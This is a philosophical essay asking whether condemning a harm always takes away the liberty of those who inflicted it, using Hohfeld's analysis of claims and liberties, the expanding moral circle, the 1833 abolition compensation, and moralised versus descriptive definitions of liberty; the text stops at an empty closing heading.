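# Does Every New Moral Prohibition Take Away Someone's Liberty?

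## The claim and the terms it uses

When a society comes to condemn a harm, the people who used to inflict it lose a permission. Philosophers and legal theorists disagree about whether they also lose liberty, and about what that would mean for the common belief that moral concern has grown over history and should keep growing. On 18 April 1864, during the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln illustrated the disagreement with a fable in his *Address at Sanitary Fair in Baltimore*, a speech at a fair in aid of Union soldiers. In the fable, a shepherd drives a wolf from a sheep's throat. The sheep thanks the shepherd as its liberator, while the wolf denounces him for the same act "as the destroyer of ...".

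The wolf stood for the slaveholder. Lincoln was speaking in Maryland, a slave state that had stayed in the Union and was then moving towards abolition, and he thanked its people for repudiating "the wolf's dictionary". He thought people used the word "liberty" for two incompatible things. Some meant that each man may do as he pleases with himself and what his labour produces, while others meant that some men may do as they please with other men and what those men produce.

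Lincoln clearly sided with the sheep, but the wolf is right that he could eat the sheep before the shepherd came and now he can't. In *The Legal Rights Debate in Analytical Jurisprudence from Bentham to Hohfeld*, the legal scholar Joseph William Singer (1983) reads the fable as a conflict between freedom of action and security. The more each person may do, the more exposed everyone is to what others do. Some people go further and argue that if every rescue of a sheep takes away some wolf's liberty, then moral concern can never simply expand, and a rule that lets it expand but never contract is either empty or self-contradictory.

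### How moral concern grows, and why someone might forbid it to shrink

A being has moral standing if it counts morally for its own sake. Denting a neighbour's car wrongs the neighbour, but most people think that kicking the neighbour's dog also wrongs the dog. The moral circle is the set of beings that a person or society regards as having moral standing.

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer did most to popularize the image, in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). (He and Joseph Singer are different people.) The book opens with a passage from the nineteenth-century historian W. E. H. Lecky, who wrote that benevolence at first embraces only the family, then a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity, and finally the animal world. Lecky thought different ages shared "a unity of tendency", but he did not expect them to share a standard of conduct.

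Peter Singer explained the tendency, which he compared to an escalator. A person who has to justify his conduct to his own group can't get far by saying "because it benefits me", so he learns to treat his interests as no more important than anyone else's in the group. Once he has accepted that, he will find it hard to say why his group's interests should outrank another group's, if his only reason is that the group is his. People lived for a long time without asking that question. Singer cites a Greek tombstone from the fifth century BC that praises a man named Pythion for killing seven enemies and then adds that he brought sorrow to no one on earth. Singer would stop expanding the circle once it includes every being that can feel pleasure or pain, though he thought it imprudent to be too firm about that.

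Concern can also grow without the circle widening, because people come to see more kinds of treatment as harm. Haslam (2016), in *Concept Creep*, argued that psychology's concepts for bad experiences and bad behaviour, such as abuse, trauma and prejudice, have expanded to cover new kinds of cases and milder ones. *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* gives the example of "bullying", which in the 1970s meant repeated and intentional aggression by a child against a less powerful child, and now commonly covers single incidents, unintended ones, and adults at work.

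In *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Rafael Ruiz (2026) distinguishes the width of the moral circle, or who has standing at all, from its depth, or how much moral weight the interests of those with standing receive. Past societies seldom denied women all standing, but they gave women's interests less weight. Much of the progress women made was therefore a gain in depth, which a count of who was inside the circle would have missed.

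An expand-only rule, or ratchet, lets moral concern grow but never shrink. Singer argued that moral concern should expand and said where it should stop, and the ratchet adds a ban on going back. The rule appeals mostly because of the historical record. Romans captured barbarians for the arena, and less than two centuries before Singer wrote, some Europeans still regarded Africans as a resource to harvest. The people who drew those boundaries seem to have had little doubt about them. If the worst errors of the past lay in counting too few beings, or counting them too little, then a rule that blocks removals guards against the most damaging kind of error, whether or not anyone can say where moral concern should end.

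Gains can also be reversed, which a working ratchet would prevent. France used to confiscate the property of foreigners who died owning land there. The Revolutionary National Assembly abolished the practice in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood, but within a few years the Code Napoléon limited the reform to foreigners whose own countries treated the French the same way. According to Peter Singer, this restriction lasted until 1819.

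Not everyone accepts the history that makes the ratchet attractive. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out that modern people have dropped almost every god, spirit and sacred place from moral concern. Gwern complains that believers in the expanding circle count each widening as progress and define their terms so that no narrowing counts. Ruiz thinks some narrowing is an improvement, such as giving less weight to the supposed interests of ancestors or sacred objects. On that view, a ratchet would lock in mistakes as well as gains.

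### Prohibitions, permissions, claims and liberties

A prohibition is a norm that makes an act wrong, such as a rule against smoking on the train. A person has a permission when he may do something. He has a weak permission when no norm forbids the act, as with humming in a park whose rules do not mention humming. He has a strong permission when a norm positively allows the act, as when a café puts up a sign welcoming dogs.

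A duty is something a person must do or must not do. If the person owes that duty to someone else, the other party has a claim. For example, if a neighbour has a duty to a landowner to stay off her field, she has a claim against him that he stay off. The duty and the claim are two descriptions of the same relation. The example comes from Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist who classified legal relations of this kind in 1913.

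A person has a bare liberty to do something when he has no duty not to do it. Joseph Singer borrows the case of a man who smokes his own cigar in his own study. Nobody has a claim that he stop, and anyone who sued him over it would lose. A bare liberty includes no protection, which Singer shows with another borrowed case. The owners of a shrimp salad tell a guest that he may eat it if he can, but they don't promise to stay out of his way. He wrongs none of them if he manages to eat it, and an owner who keeps hold of the dish doesn't wrong him either. If he had bought the salad, other people would have a duty to him to leave it alone. He would then have a protected liberty, which is a bare liberty together with claims that others not interfere.

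Prohibitions also differ in what enforces them. When someone accepts a moral prohibition, his own conscience enforces it. Other people's disapproval enforces a social prohibition, and the courts and police enforce a legal one. People are often subject to one kind without the others. A motorist who overstays a parking meter breaks the law but may feel no guilt. A vegetarian may believe it wrong to kill animals for food in a town where the law allows it and all her friends do it. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell describe a gay man who still feels shame and guilt, or denies himself love altogether, after the state has repealed its laws against homosexuality and his neighbours have stopped caring. They count his conscience as a limit on his liberty in its own right. A change of moral opinion might therefore reduce someone's liberty before any legislature acts.

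### The argument in six steps

1. To condemn a harm is to forbid the acts that cause it.
2. Forbidding an act ends a permission to do it.
3. Ending a permission contracts the liberty of whoever had it.
4. Respect for a person's liberty is part of moral concern for that person.
5. So every expansion of concern for one party contracts concern for another.
6. So a rule against all contraction of concern forbids every expansion of it.

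The cigar smoker's children sit in the study with him, and for years nobody in the house thinks about the smoke. Then the family comes to believe that it injures the children. Condemning the injury means saying that he may no longer smoke near them, so he is free to do one thing fewer in his own study. If caring about him includes caring about what he is free to do, then the family's concern for him has shrunk as its concern for the children has grown. By this argument, a family that had sworn never to let its concern for anyone shrink should have kept allowing the smoke. The argument has the same form when the smoker is replaced by a slaveholder, which is a reason to suspect that one of its steps is wrong, though it doesn't show which one.

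People dispute nearly all of these steps. One objection to the first is that a person can condemn or regret a harm without forbidding everything that causes it. Much of Joseph Singer's article is about *damnum absque injuria*, the legal term for damage for which the law gives no redress. A shop may legally ruin a competitor by selling the same goods for less, and a person who injures another without negligence may owe nothing. A defender of the argument could answer that in such cases the law recognizes the harm but does not condemn it. That reply saves the step by making it close to a definition of "condemn".

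The second step raises the narrower question of whether someone can lose permission for an act that no norm had ever mentioned. The smoker's family had never thought about smoking in the study, so they had never given permission for it.

Most of the disagreement concerns the third step, and it is the same disagreement Lincoln described. On a descriptive understanding, liberty is not being prevented or forbidden from acting, whatever the moral quality of the act, so the wolf loses some. On a moralised understanding, only being *wrongly* prevented reduces liberty, so a just prohibition takes none away and the wolf never had the liberty he claims to have lost. Joseph Singer finds something close to the moralised understanding in Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and John Austin, who in his account treated legal liberties as permissions to do what hurts nobody else. If liberty is defined that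 way, and rights are defined as complete protection from harm, the conflict between freedom and security disappears, but Singer thinks this merely hides it. Buchanan and Powell use "liberty" descriptively when they write that morality "necessarily involves constraints on liberty", and they allow that dropping a valid norm might make people freer without making anything better. A prohibition that closes one option for a person may also protect several others that he values more, which raises the further question of whether it reduces his liberty overall.

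Few people would flatly deny the fourth step, that respect for someone's liberty is part of concern for them, but how they understand it makes a large difference to the fifth. Peter Singer bases ethics on the equal consideration of interests, so the smoker's wish for a cigar counts as much as anyone else's similar wish, but the harm to the children's lungs outweighs it. On this account, the smoker has lost a permission, but others owe him as much concern as before. Someone who measures concern by what a person is left free to do will say that the concern has shrunk.

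Ruiz's distinction between width and depth also bears on the fifth step. The smoker is still inside the circle, so if "concern" means standing, it hasn't contracted. A commenter on the forum post *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)* draws a similar distinction, expecting that beings will rarely fall out of the circle in societies like ours but that the amount of concern they get should rise and fall constantly, with trade-offs that are close to zero-sum. This doesn't support the fifth step, because the commenter is talking about how far people weigh one another's needs and how much help they give. More available help would ease those trade-offs, but it wouldn't make up for the wolf's loss, which doesn't come from scarcity.

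Whether the sixth step follows depends on what the rule protects from shrinking, which could be standing, weight, legal protections or liberties. Only a rule that covers liberties, or counts their loss as a loss of concern, runs into the contradiction. Such a rule would also block the lifting of many prohibitions. Buchanan and Powell count it as progress when people stop condemning things they never had good reason to condemn, such as lending money at interest, a change known as demoralization. But a ban on interest at least nominally protects borrowers, so lifting it would reduce concern for them, and the rule would forbid that. About the only reforms it would clearly allow are repeals of prohibitions that protect no one, such as the biblical ban on wearing two kinds of fibre in one garment.

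## Whether forbidding an act always ends a permission

The argument starts from the claims that condemning a harm means forbidding the acts that cause it, and that forbidding an act ends a permission to do it. Bentham, in *Principles of the Civil Code*, thought something very close to the second claim was "almost self-evident". He wrote that everything a legislator hands out is either a right, which benefits the person who holds it, or an obligation, which burdens the person who has to fulfil it. Legislators create the two together, because they can only give one person a right by putting someone else under an obligation. Someone owns a field, for example, because everyone else has an obligation not to touch what grows there. Imposing that obligation turns acts that people could previously do without punishment into offences. Bentham concluded that the law can't protect anyone's body, property,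 reputation or even liberty without taking away some liberty.

He didn't think this was an argument against rights, because in his view people gain far more from them than they give up, even under a bad government. But he wanted legislators to count every obligation as a loss, and he scorned people who hid the loss by defining liberty as the power to do whatever hurts no one.

The claim is too broad because people use the word "right" for more than one thing. In *The Nature of Rights*, the philosopher Leif Wenar (2005) describes a sheriff who has a legal right to break down a door that a fleeing suspect has locked behind him. Most people have a duty not to break down doors. The sheriff's right is just the absence of that duty, so a legislature that grants it gives the sheriff a liberty and takes none from anyone else, although the suspect loses protection for his door.

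### Claims and liberties

Wesley Hohfeld's classification shows which rights cost someone a liberty, and why. Hohfeld noticed that lawyers used "right" for four different legal relations and often slid from one to another by mistake. Two of the four matter here, the claim and the liberty. Matthew Kramer, in *Legal Rights and Moral Rights* (2025), sets out how they connect. A claim and its matching duty are one relation, as in the case of the landowner's field. Duties and liberties are opposites: if Mary owes John a duty to pay him £100, then she is not at liberty, as far as John is concerned, to keep the money. For a harmful act A, this gives a chain of equivalences:

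- X has a claim against Y that Y not do A
- exactly when Y owes X a duty not to do A
- exactly when Y has no liberty, as against X, to do A.

These are three descriptions of a single fact. To create a new claim is to remove a liberty, so the first can't happen without the second.

Every relation of this kind is either a claim or a liberty, so we can count them. If Ann, Ben and Cara share a flat, each can annoy each of the other two by eating their food or by drumming while they sleep. That makes 3 people × 2 others × 2 acts = 12 relations. In each relation, either the person affected has a claim that the other not do the act, or the other is at liberty, as against that person, to do it.

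Suppose that Ann and Ben have each got both flatmates to agree to leave their food alone, but Cara has only just moved in and hasn't. Ann then has two claims and Ben has two. The other eight relations are liberties. All three may drum as far as the other two are concerned, which makes six, and Ann and Ben may both eat Cara's food. Then Ben promises Cara that he will stop drumming at night. There are now five claims and seven liberties. In general, for *n* people and *m* acts,

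claims + liberties = *n* × (*n* − 1) × *m*

and because the right-hand side stays fixed, each new claim removes exactly one liberty, which always belongs to somebody other than the person who gains the claim.

The count is exact but measures very little. If Ben makes the same promise to Ann, the count rises to six claims and six liberties, but the second promise hardly changes what he can do. He already couldn't drum at night without wronging someone, unless Cara was away. The count also treats a claim against being murdered as equal to a claim to one's own yoghurt, and the totals would change if drumming before midnight and drumming after it were treated as two acts. Hohfeld's scheme therefore supports the view that some liberty is lost whenever a claim is created, but it can't show whether the loss is large.

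The loss may also be smaller than it looks because a person who loses the liberty to do something can keep her claims against interference. In Kramer's example, Mary may owe John a duty not to do a certain thing while John owes Mary a duty not to prevent her from doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* discusses the case of someone who joins a bigoted association. She may be acting wrongly, and it may still be wrong for anyone to stop her. If her neighbours come to condemn bigotry, they can take away her moral permission to join without taking away any of her protection against interference.

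Some philosophers doubt that claims and duties match as neatly as Hohfeld thought. The same entry reports an example from the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, in which a law gives children a right to a share of a dead parent's estate. The right holds against the executor, so until a court appoints one, the children have a right but nobody has the corresponding duty. A society might likewise decide that orphans have a right to care before it has worked out who must provide it. If these are real claims, then concern can grow for a while without anyone losing a liberty. A strict follower of Hohfeld would reply that the children have only the prospect of a claim until somebody has the duty. On either view, whoever acquires the duty loses a liberty at that point.

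### Duties owed to no one

The count also leaves out duties that a person owes to nobody. In 1822 the British Parliament made it an offence to beat or ill-treat horses, cattle and sheep cruelly. A lawyer who thinks that only persons can hold rights will say that a carter who may no longer flog his horse owes this duty to the public at large or to no one, but not to the horse. Joseph Singer quotes another work in which Bentham allowed a similar exception, holding that a legal duty gives someone else a right unless the duty is purely self-regarding. A law against getting drunk alone at home would create an offence without giving anyone a claim.

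If the carter is one of three people, and neither of the others has a claim that he spare the horse, then he is still at liberty, as against each of them, to flog it. The number of these liberties is the same before and after the 1822 law. But a magistrate would now fine him for flogging the horse, so he has lost a permission of some kind. "Permission" can mean a liberty as against a particular party, or it can mean having no duty of any kind to refrain. A duty owed to no one ends the second kind of permission but not the first.

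On the lawyer's view, the carter has lost a permission and nobody has gained a claim, which makes it harder to show that every lost permission is matched by somebody's gain. The carter's loss is matched only if the horse can hold claims, and that depends on the horse's moral standing, a question outside Hohfeld's scheme.

### Permission by silence and permission by grant

Logicians who study obligation and permission usually take "forbidden" to mean "not permitted". On that definition an act can't be both forbidden and permitted, so the second step needs no argument. The Swedish writer Erik Ryding (1982) applies the same thought to law, writing that an act either falls under some penal provision or doesn't, so one might think it must be either forbidden or permitted. He also distinguishes legal punishment from the use of force. When Poland's military government interned members of the trade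 union Solidarity after 13 December 1981, it declared that internment was a precaution, not a punishment. A government can intern people who have done nothing forbidden. They lose a great deal of freedom, but no rule has ended their permission to do what they were doing before.

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright was more cautious about the definition. In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his *Norm and Action*, he accepted that "must not" can be defined in terms of "ought", because forbidding an act is the same as ordering someone to refrain from it. For example, a rule against smoking orders people who are smoking to stop and people who aren't smoking not to start. But he left open whether "may" can be defined in terms of "must not", and he used a separate symbol for permissions.

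The distinction between weak and strong permission is his, and it gives one reason for caution. Bentham had made a similar distinction. According to Singer, Bentham recognised three kinds of legal permission. A legislature may repeal an earlier prohibition, declare that people are free to do something in order to settle doubts, or say nothing about the matter. The first two are strong permissions and the third is a weak one. Bentham thought the third kind was by far the largest, and compared legal duties to islands in an ocean of liberty.

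For weak permissions the second step is true by definition. A weak permission is the absence of a prohibition, so a prohibition ends it. For strong permissions the step is only sometimes true. Von Wright assumed that an authority doesn't forbid what it strongly permits, which is reasonable for a single authority with consistent rules. But people live under several authorities at once. Suppose a café owner has put up a sign welcoming dogs and the city then bans dogs from every place that serves food. Her customers have lost their weak permission, because a rule now forbids them to bring a dog in, but they still have the owner's strong permission. If she replaces the sign with a ban of her own, they lose that too. And if a national law entitles blind people to take guide dogs anywhere, a court may strike down the city's ban as it applies to them, in which case their permission outlasts the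 prohibition.

Similarly, moral condemnation usually leaves legal permissions in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of exploiting tax havens, which may be morally wrong even though people have a legal right to do it. If public opinion turns against tax havens, their users lose their neighbours' approval and perhaps a clear conscience, but they keep that legal right.

The man who smokes in his study with his children is a harder case because nobody ever gave him permission. Von Wright thought of a permission as something that an authority gives to someone. He doubted that moral principles are rules given by an authority, since anyone who thinks they are should be able to say who gave them, and the only candidate he mentions is God. If nobody issued the moral law, then nobody gave the smoker moral permission either. His smoking was simply not prohibited, and his family's change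 of mind ended that by definition. The second step is therefore true of him, but only trivially.

### Harms that the law allows

According to Singer, Mill, Bentham and Austin held that legal liberties cover only harmless acts. If so, forbidding a harmful act takes away nobody's liberty. They classed protection from harm separately, as security. They also thought other people should have a duty not to interfere with anyone's liberty, since nobody has a legitimate interest in stopping what doesn't affect him. Mill thought each person is sovereign over his own body and mind, but that definite damage to someone else takes a case out of the province of liberty. Austin's example was a man who may pull down his own house, but not in a way that injures his neighbours.

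Bentham used a separate term, "powers", for exceptional permissions to affect other people against their will, such as a police officer's permission to make an arrest. Singer still counts him as a member of this school, though the *Civil Code* shows that Bentham also believed in a liberty to do harm.

Singer thinks Mill's own discussion of alcohol shows the problem with defining harm too broadly. A campaigner for prohibition argued that the trade in strong drink endangered her security by constantly stirring up disorder. Mill called her principle monstrous because it would justify any interference with liberty. But according to Singer, she was only applying Mill's rule, since other people's drinking does make her less secure. If every effect on others counts as harm, almost no acts are harmless, and a theory meant to limit government would justify a vast amount of regulation.

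A closer look at how much harm the courts allowed finally discredited the theory. In 1879 Edward Weeks published a treatise on *damnum absque injuria*, or damage without legal redress. In some American states, a landowner could put up a building that blocked the light to his neighbour's windows, however long the neighbour had enjoyed it. A churchgoer who sued a fellow member for ruining services with loud singing, reading and talking recovered nothing. In 1894 Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, described a man who opens a shop in a village that can support only one of its kind. The man is within his rights even though he expects and intends to ruin the deserving widow who already keeps a shop there.

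Mill and Bentham knew that the law sometimes permits harm, and Mill defended economic competition as one such case, but they treated these cases as exceptions. Later writers recognized that the exceptions were very common and often had good reasons behind them, since nobody would want a law that made it impossible to compete or to build. Singer traces the change in John Salmond, who wrote in 1893 that the law generally forbids people to interfere harmfully with one another. By 1907 Salmond held the reverse, that people may cause harm unless a specific rule forbids it. Between those dates, he had begun to pair every legal liberty with the exposure of whoever might suffer from it, and Hohfeld got his scheme from this pairing.

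The newcomer's liberty to ruin the widow and her lack of a claim against him are therefore the same fact. If a legislature gave her that claim, it would take away a permission he really had. A defender of the theory of harmless liberty could deny this only by pretending that the law had never allowed him to ruin her. Singer's history is convincing as a description of law, and it means that a legal ban on a previously lawful harm always ends a legal permission. It doesn't follow that anyone loses a *moral* permission, because a court's refusal to compensate the widow doesn't settle whether it is right to ruin her.

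### Wrongs that were wrong all along

Some prohibitions create the wrong that they forbid. Parking on the north side of the street on Tuesdays, for example, is fine until the council bans it. Other prohibitions seem to recognise an existing wrong, and these matter most to the history of moral concern. Slavery did not become wrong when people noticed that it was. If it was wrong all along, slaveholders never had moral permission to hold slaves, so abolition could not have taken that permission away.

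This reply is a good one, but whether it works depends on what "permission" means. Wenar's analysis allows for at least three readings, since having a right to do something may mean having no legal duty, no moral duty or no customary duty to refrain from it. For the present argument it helps to divide the ground slightly differently:

- An act is permitted in fact if it isn't morally wrong, whatever anyone thinks.
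- It is believed permitted if the person who does it, or people generally, think that it isn't wrong.
- It is socially permitted if neither law nor public opinion stands against it.

An act can be morally permitted, believed to be permitted, or allowed by a society, and these often differ. An abolitionist living in Jamaica in 1800 believed that slaveholding was wrong, while the law and most of her white neighbours allowed it. The reply is right that nobody can withdraw a moral permission that never existed. But people who had believed slavery was permitted stopped believing it, and societies that had allowed it began to punish it. People lost a permission in both of those senses, so the second step of the argument still holds.

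Even the first kind of permission is less simple than the reply suggests. Suppose the smoker lived when no one could have known that his smoke would injure the children. If the wrongness of an act depends on its actual effects on people, he was never permitted to smoke near them. But if it depends on what he could reasonably have believed, he had a real moral permission until the evidence arrived. On this second view, some discovered wrongs end permissions in every sense. The view gives a slaveholder little support, since nobody needed new evidence to know that whipping hurts people. The reply also assumes that some acts are wrong regardless of what people think of them. Someone who rejects that assumption can speak only of the other two kinds of permission.

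Courts can also treat a wrong as one that existed before they ruled on it. In *Somerset v Stewart* (1772), which the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies (IALS 2021) includes in the background to abolition, Lord Mansfield had to decide whether a master could force an enslaved man out of England to sell him in Jamaica. Mansfield held that only positive law could support slavery. He found no English law that allowed what the master had done, and he freed the man, although Parliament had passed no new prohibition. In most matters English judges treated whatever the law didn't forbid as permitted, but here Mansfield demanded a strong permission and, finding none, concluded that the master had never been entitled to act as he did.

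### What Britain paid the slaveholders for

When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the colonies, it promised slave owners reasonable compensation for "being deprived of their Right to such Services", according to the preamble to the *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833*, as reproduced in the Irish Statute Book. The sum was £20 million, and section 24 allowed the Treasury to borrow all of it. The National Archives' *1833 abolition of slavery act and compensation claims* records that the scheme concerned investors as well as the owners of estates.

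The Act gave no money to the people it freed, and it did not free most of them at once. According to IALS, only children under six became free when it came into force on 1 August 1834. The rest had to keep working as "apprenticed labourers" until they were freed at midnight on 31 July 1838.

The money compensated owners for losing a right to enslaved people's services. In Hohfeld's terms, that right is a claim, and the enslaved person had the matching legal duty to work. When Parliament lifted that duty, the enslaved person gained a liberty and the owner lost a claim. The owner also lost liberties, such as those to confine or sell people, and the people he had held gained matching claims against him. Abolition therefore reduced some people's liberty to protect others, but it also gave liberty to people whom the law had bound. The apprenticeship scheme delayed some of that liberty for another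 four years.

The payment is strong evidence that abolition took something from the owners. They had a legal entitlement that people bought, sold and invested in, and Parliament knew that it was ending it. The payment is much weaker evidence that they had ever been *morally* permitted to hold slaves. A state might compensate people for having relied on its laws while admitting that the laws were indefensible, or it might pay simply because a bill would fail otherwise. But the preamble describes both freedom and compensation as "just and expedient", so Parliament seems to have thought, or at least was willing to put on record, that it owed the owners something. An abolitionist could accept that the owners had lost a legal right and still deny that they deserved any compensation.

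Of the three kinds of permission, an expand-only rule most naturally governs social permission, since legislatures and communities can decide never to repeal a protection. It could also govern belief, but then a person who had come to think an act harmful could never decide that he had been mistaken. It couldn't govern what is permitted in fact, because nobody makes slavery wrong, or keeps it wrong, by resolving never to reverse the judgment that it is wrong.

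But prohibitions do take something away in two areas, belief and social permission. A defender of the rule therefore can't answer the charge of contradiction just by pointing out that slaveholders never had a moral permission, because his rule doesn't apply to moral permissions of that kind. He could rewrite it to protect only the liberties people were morally entitled to have, and it would then clearly allow abolition. To apply the rewritten rule, though, he has to know which liberties those are, and many slaveholders in 1833 would have said that theirs were among them. Much of the original rule's appeal was that it seemed to work for people who didn't trust their own judgment on such questions.

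### Condemning without forbidding

The second step, then, holds for weak permissions and for most of the permissions that law and custom give. The first step, that to condemn a harm is to forbid the acts that cause it, is less secure. Bentham held that every coercive law restricts liberty, and that this is a sufficient reason against it even if there are no others, so anyone who proposes such a law has to show that the reason for it is weightier. A legislator can therefore agree that some harm is bad, and that this counts in favour of a ban, and still vote against the ban. Mill, too, thought that harm to others didn't always justify interference, although nothing else could. For example, he thought that people who lose a competitive examination suffer a real loss that nobody should prevent.

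In these cases someone condemns a harm without making it illegal, but he may still have forbidden it morally. Sometimes he hasn't, because an act is permissible when the reasons for it outweigh a good reason against it. Someone who drives home along a country road at night may come to care about the hedgehogs he might run over. He thinks their deaths are bad and would be sorry to cause one, but he doesn't conclude that he must stop driving after dark. Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of a woman who finds an ailing violinist plugged into her kidneys also depends on the difference between a bad outcome and a forbidden act. Thomson thinks the woman may unplug him, although his death would be terrible.

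The first step is true if "condemn" means judging that an act is wrong, all things considered, because that judgment is already a moral prohibition. It is false if "condemn" means counting a harm as a reason against whatever causes it. Much of what people call moral concern is condemnation in this second sense. Someone can start giving weight to a being's interests long before deciding that any particular way of treating it is wrong.

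A weaker version of the step is harder to reject. New concern for a being seems bound to end some permission in some possible situation, even if most acts that harm the being remain permitted, because a reason that could never change what anyone ought to do would hardly be a reason at all. The driver may still go home at night, but he may no longer swerve to hit a hedgehog for fun, and he probably ought to brake for one if the road behind him is empty. He used to be free to do as he liked in both cases. How much anyone gives up depends on how much weight the new interests have and how often they conflict with other people's plans, and a driver who lives in the middle of a city may never give up anything.

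## Whether a freedom to harm others counts as liberty

The third step of the argument is that ending a permission reduces the liberty of whoever had it. Article 4 of the French Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen (1789) contradicts this by defining liberty as being able to do anything that doesn't harm others. On that definition, nobody ever had the liberty to whip a slave, so a government that bans whipping takes no liberty away.

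### Definitions that leave out wrongdoing

John Locke had reached a similar conclusion a century earlier. In the chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that SparkNotes reproduces as *Of Paternal Power*, he argued that infants are not yet free because free people live under a law they can understand, and infants can't yet reason. He then had to explain how living under a law could make anyone free. He wrote that it is wrong to call a law confinement if it "hedges us in only from bogs and precipices".

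Locke's image of a fence around a bog suits a law that protects the person it restrains. A walker has no complaint against the fence, since he never wanted to drown. Abolition in 1833, by contrast, denied slaveholders something they wanted and profited from, for other people's benefit. Locke's definition of freedom covers this case better than his image does. He defined freedom as a liberty to order one's person, actions and property as one likes within the laws one lives under, and denied that it is a liberty for every man to do whatever he likes. Elsewhere in the treatise he called what falls outside liberty "licence".

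The American philosopher Robert Nozick based the distinction on rights. His *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is among the political philosophy books most often assigned to college students, according to Jacobin's *How Capitalism Undermines Freedom* (2024). In its best-known example, everyone starts with a fair share of money, but Wilt Chamberlain ends up far richer than the many basketball fans who choose to pay to watch him. To restore the original pattern, the state would have to keep interfering with what people freely do with their money, so Nozick concluded that liberty upsets patterns.

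But private property also needs constant interference, because somebody has to keep everyone else off it. As Bader explains in *Liberty and justice*, Nozick could say that only the egalitarian state restricts liberty because he didn't count interference with people who had no right to do what they were doing. Bader sorts a person's situation into three kinds, which the cigar smoker can illustrate:

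- He is *free* to smoke in his study if he has no duty not to, and nobody is violating his rights by stopping him.
- He is *unfree* to smoke there if he has no duty not to, but somebody violates his rights by stopping him, for example by locking him out of his own study.
- He is *not-free* to smoke there if he has a duty not to, as he does when his children are in the room. Someone who then takes the cigar away doesn't make him unfree.

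If smoking near the children was wrong all along, the smoker was never free to do it, and the third step fails. But a new duty does leave a person free to do fewer things. Ben was free to drum at night until he promised his flatmate not to. Afterwards he was not-free to drum, although nobody had infringed his liberty. So even under a moralised definition of this kind, the third step still holds for promises, parking rules and anything else that makes an innocent act wrong.

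Moralised definitions also differ over whether liberty depends on the morality of the interference, of the act it prevents, or of both. Kramer (2013), in *Working on the Inside*, describes one definition on which people lose liberty only when it is wrong to stop them, and another on which they lose it only when what they wanted to do was legitimate. If a government wrongly bars a woman from joining a bigoted association, she loses liberty on the first definition but not on the second, because joining was wrong too. Bader's scheme requires both conditions, so it doesn't count her as unfree either.

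In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguishes freedom from liberty. A person's *freedom* is his power to act however he might wish, without constraints or threats from other people or the state. His *liberty* is only the part of that freedom that the state can't take away without denying him equal concern or responsibility for his own life. A ban on murder therefore takes away some of his freedom but none of his liberty. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dworkin thought the same of laws against theft and pollution, and even of seat belt laws. Religious persecution does take away liberty, because it takes over a decision that each person should make for himself.

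Dworkin began by supposing that liberty is doing what one wants. A government would then restrict liberty whenever it banned rape or arson. If liberty in this sense were valuable for its own sake, every such ban would give us something to regret, even when it was necessary. Hardly anyone feels that regret, so Dworkin concluded that people must value something other than liberty in this sense.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* reports that attempts to distinguish "liberty" from "freedom" haven't caught on, and that other European languages have only one word for both. Even someone who accepts Dworkin's distinction can restate the third step as a claim about freedom, and Dworkin would have to agree with it. He would then reject the fourth step, because he didn't think that concern for a person includes concern for that person's freedom to commit arson.

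### Bentham's question and the murderer in his cell

Bentham thought definitions like the one in Article 4 perverted the language. He asked, "The liberty of doing evil, is it not liberty?" and, if it isn't, what we should call it. He pointed out that people talk of taking liberty away from fools and wicked persons because they abuse it, which would make no sense if such persons had never had any.

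He also made the practical objection that if liberty covers only what hurts nobody, a man can't know whether he is at liberty to do something until he has examined all its consequences. An officer of justice would have no liberty to punish a thief unless he was sure the punishment wouldn't hurt the thief.

This objection is a serious problem for Article 4, which adds that only the law can fix the limits of liberty. That removes the uncertainty, but it also means that citizens could never complain that a law had taken away any of their liberty. Article 5 is meant to prevent this by allowing the law to forbid only what harms society, so someone has to examine consequences after all. The objection is less serious for Nozick. A shopkeeper who opens next door to a struggling widow may not know whether he will ruin her, but he can know that he is violating none of her rights.

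Isaiah Berlin, whose lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) shaped most later discussion of the subject, took Bentham's side. He defined political liberty as the area within which a person can act unobstructed by others. He accepted laws that reduce this area for a good reason. But European Liberal Forum's *Two Concepts of Liberty by Isaiah Berlin* (2023) explains that he wanted people to recognise that such laws curtail freedom, because he distrusted demagogues who present an infringement of liberty as an increase in it. He wrote that "liberty is liberty, not equality or fairness or justice". A government that can tell people they have lost no liberty doesn't have to justify the restriction.

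The best-known counterexample to Nozick comes from the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen. If only violations of rights reduce freedom, then a properly convicted murderer locked in a cell is not unfree. An innocent man held under identical conditions in the next cell is unfree, but if an appeal court discovers that he was guilty after all, then he was never unfree. Matt Zwolinski, a libertarian with no political interest in undermining Nozick, raises the same objection in *Against Moralized Freedom*.

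Zwolinski takes the moralised view to imply that the murderer is free, which isn't quite fair to every version of it. On Bader's scheme, the murderer is not-free to leave, because he has no right to. Bader replies to the objection at more length in *Moralizing Liberty*, where he calls it one of the main reasons people give for rejecting moralised accounts. But he still has to deny that the guards have made the murderer unfree, and almost anyone would say they have. We can already mark the difference between the two prisoners by saying that one of them deserves to be there.

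However, the descriptive view supports the third step less firmly than Bentham assumed. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, describes a strict version, going back to Thomas Hobbes, on which a person is free to do whatever nothing physically prevents him from doing. On this version, forbidding an act doesn't by itself reduce anyone's liberty. A vegetarian who comes to believe that eating meat is wrong is still able to eat it. An enforced law does reduce liberty, but less directly. Someone can usually commit arson despite the police, but he probably can't do so and then spend the summer at the seaside. Kramer, who holds a similar view, would say that the law has removed a combination of freedoms. So a follower of Hobbes can accept the third step for laws that the police enforce and reject it for changes of conscience.

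### What each definition costs

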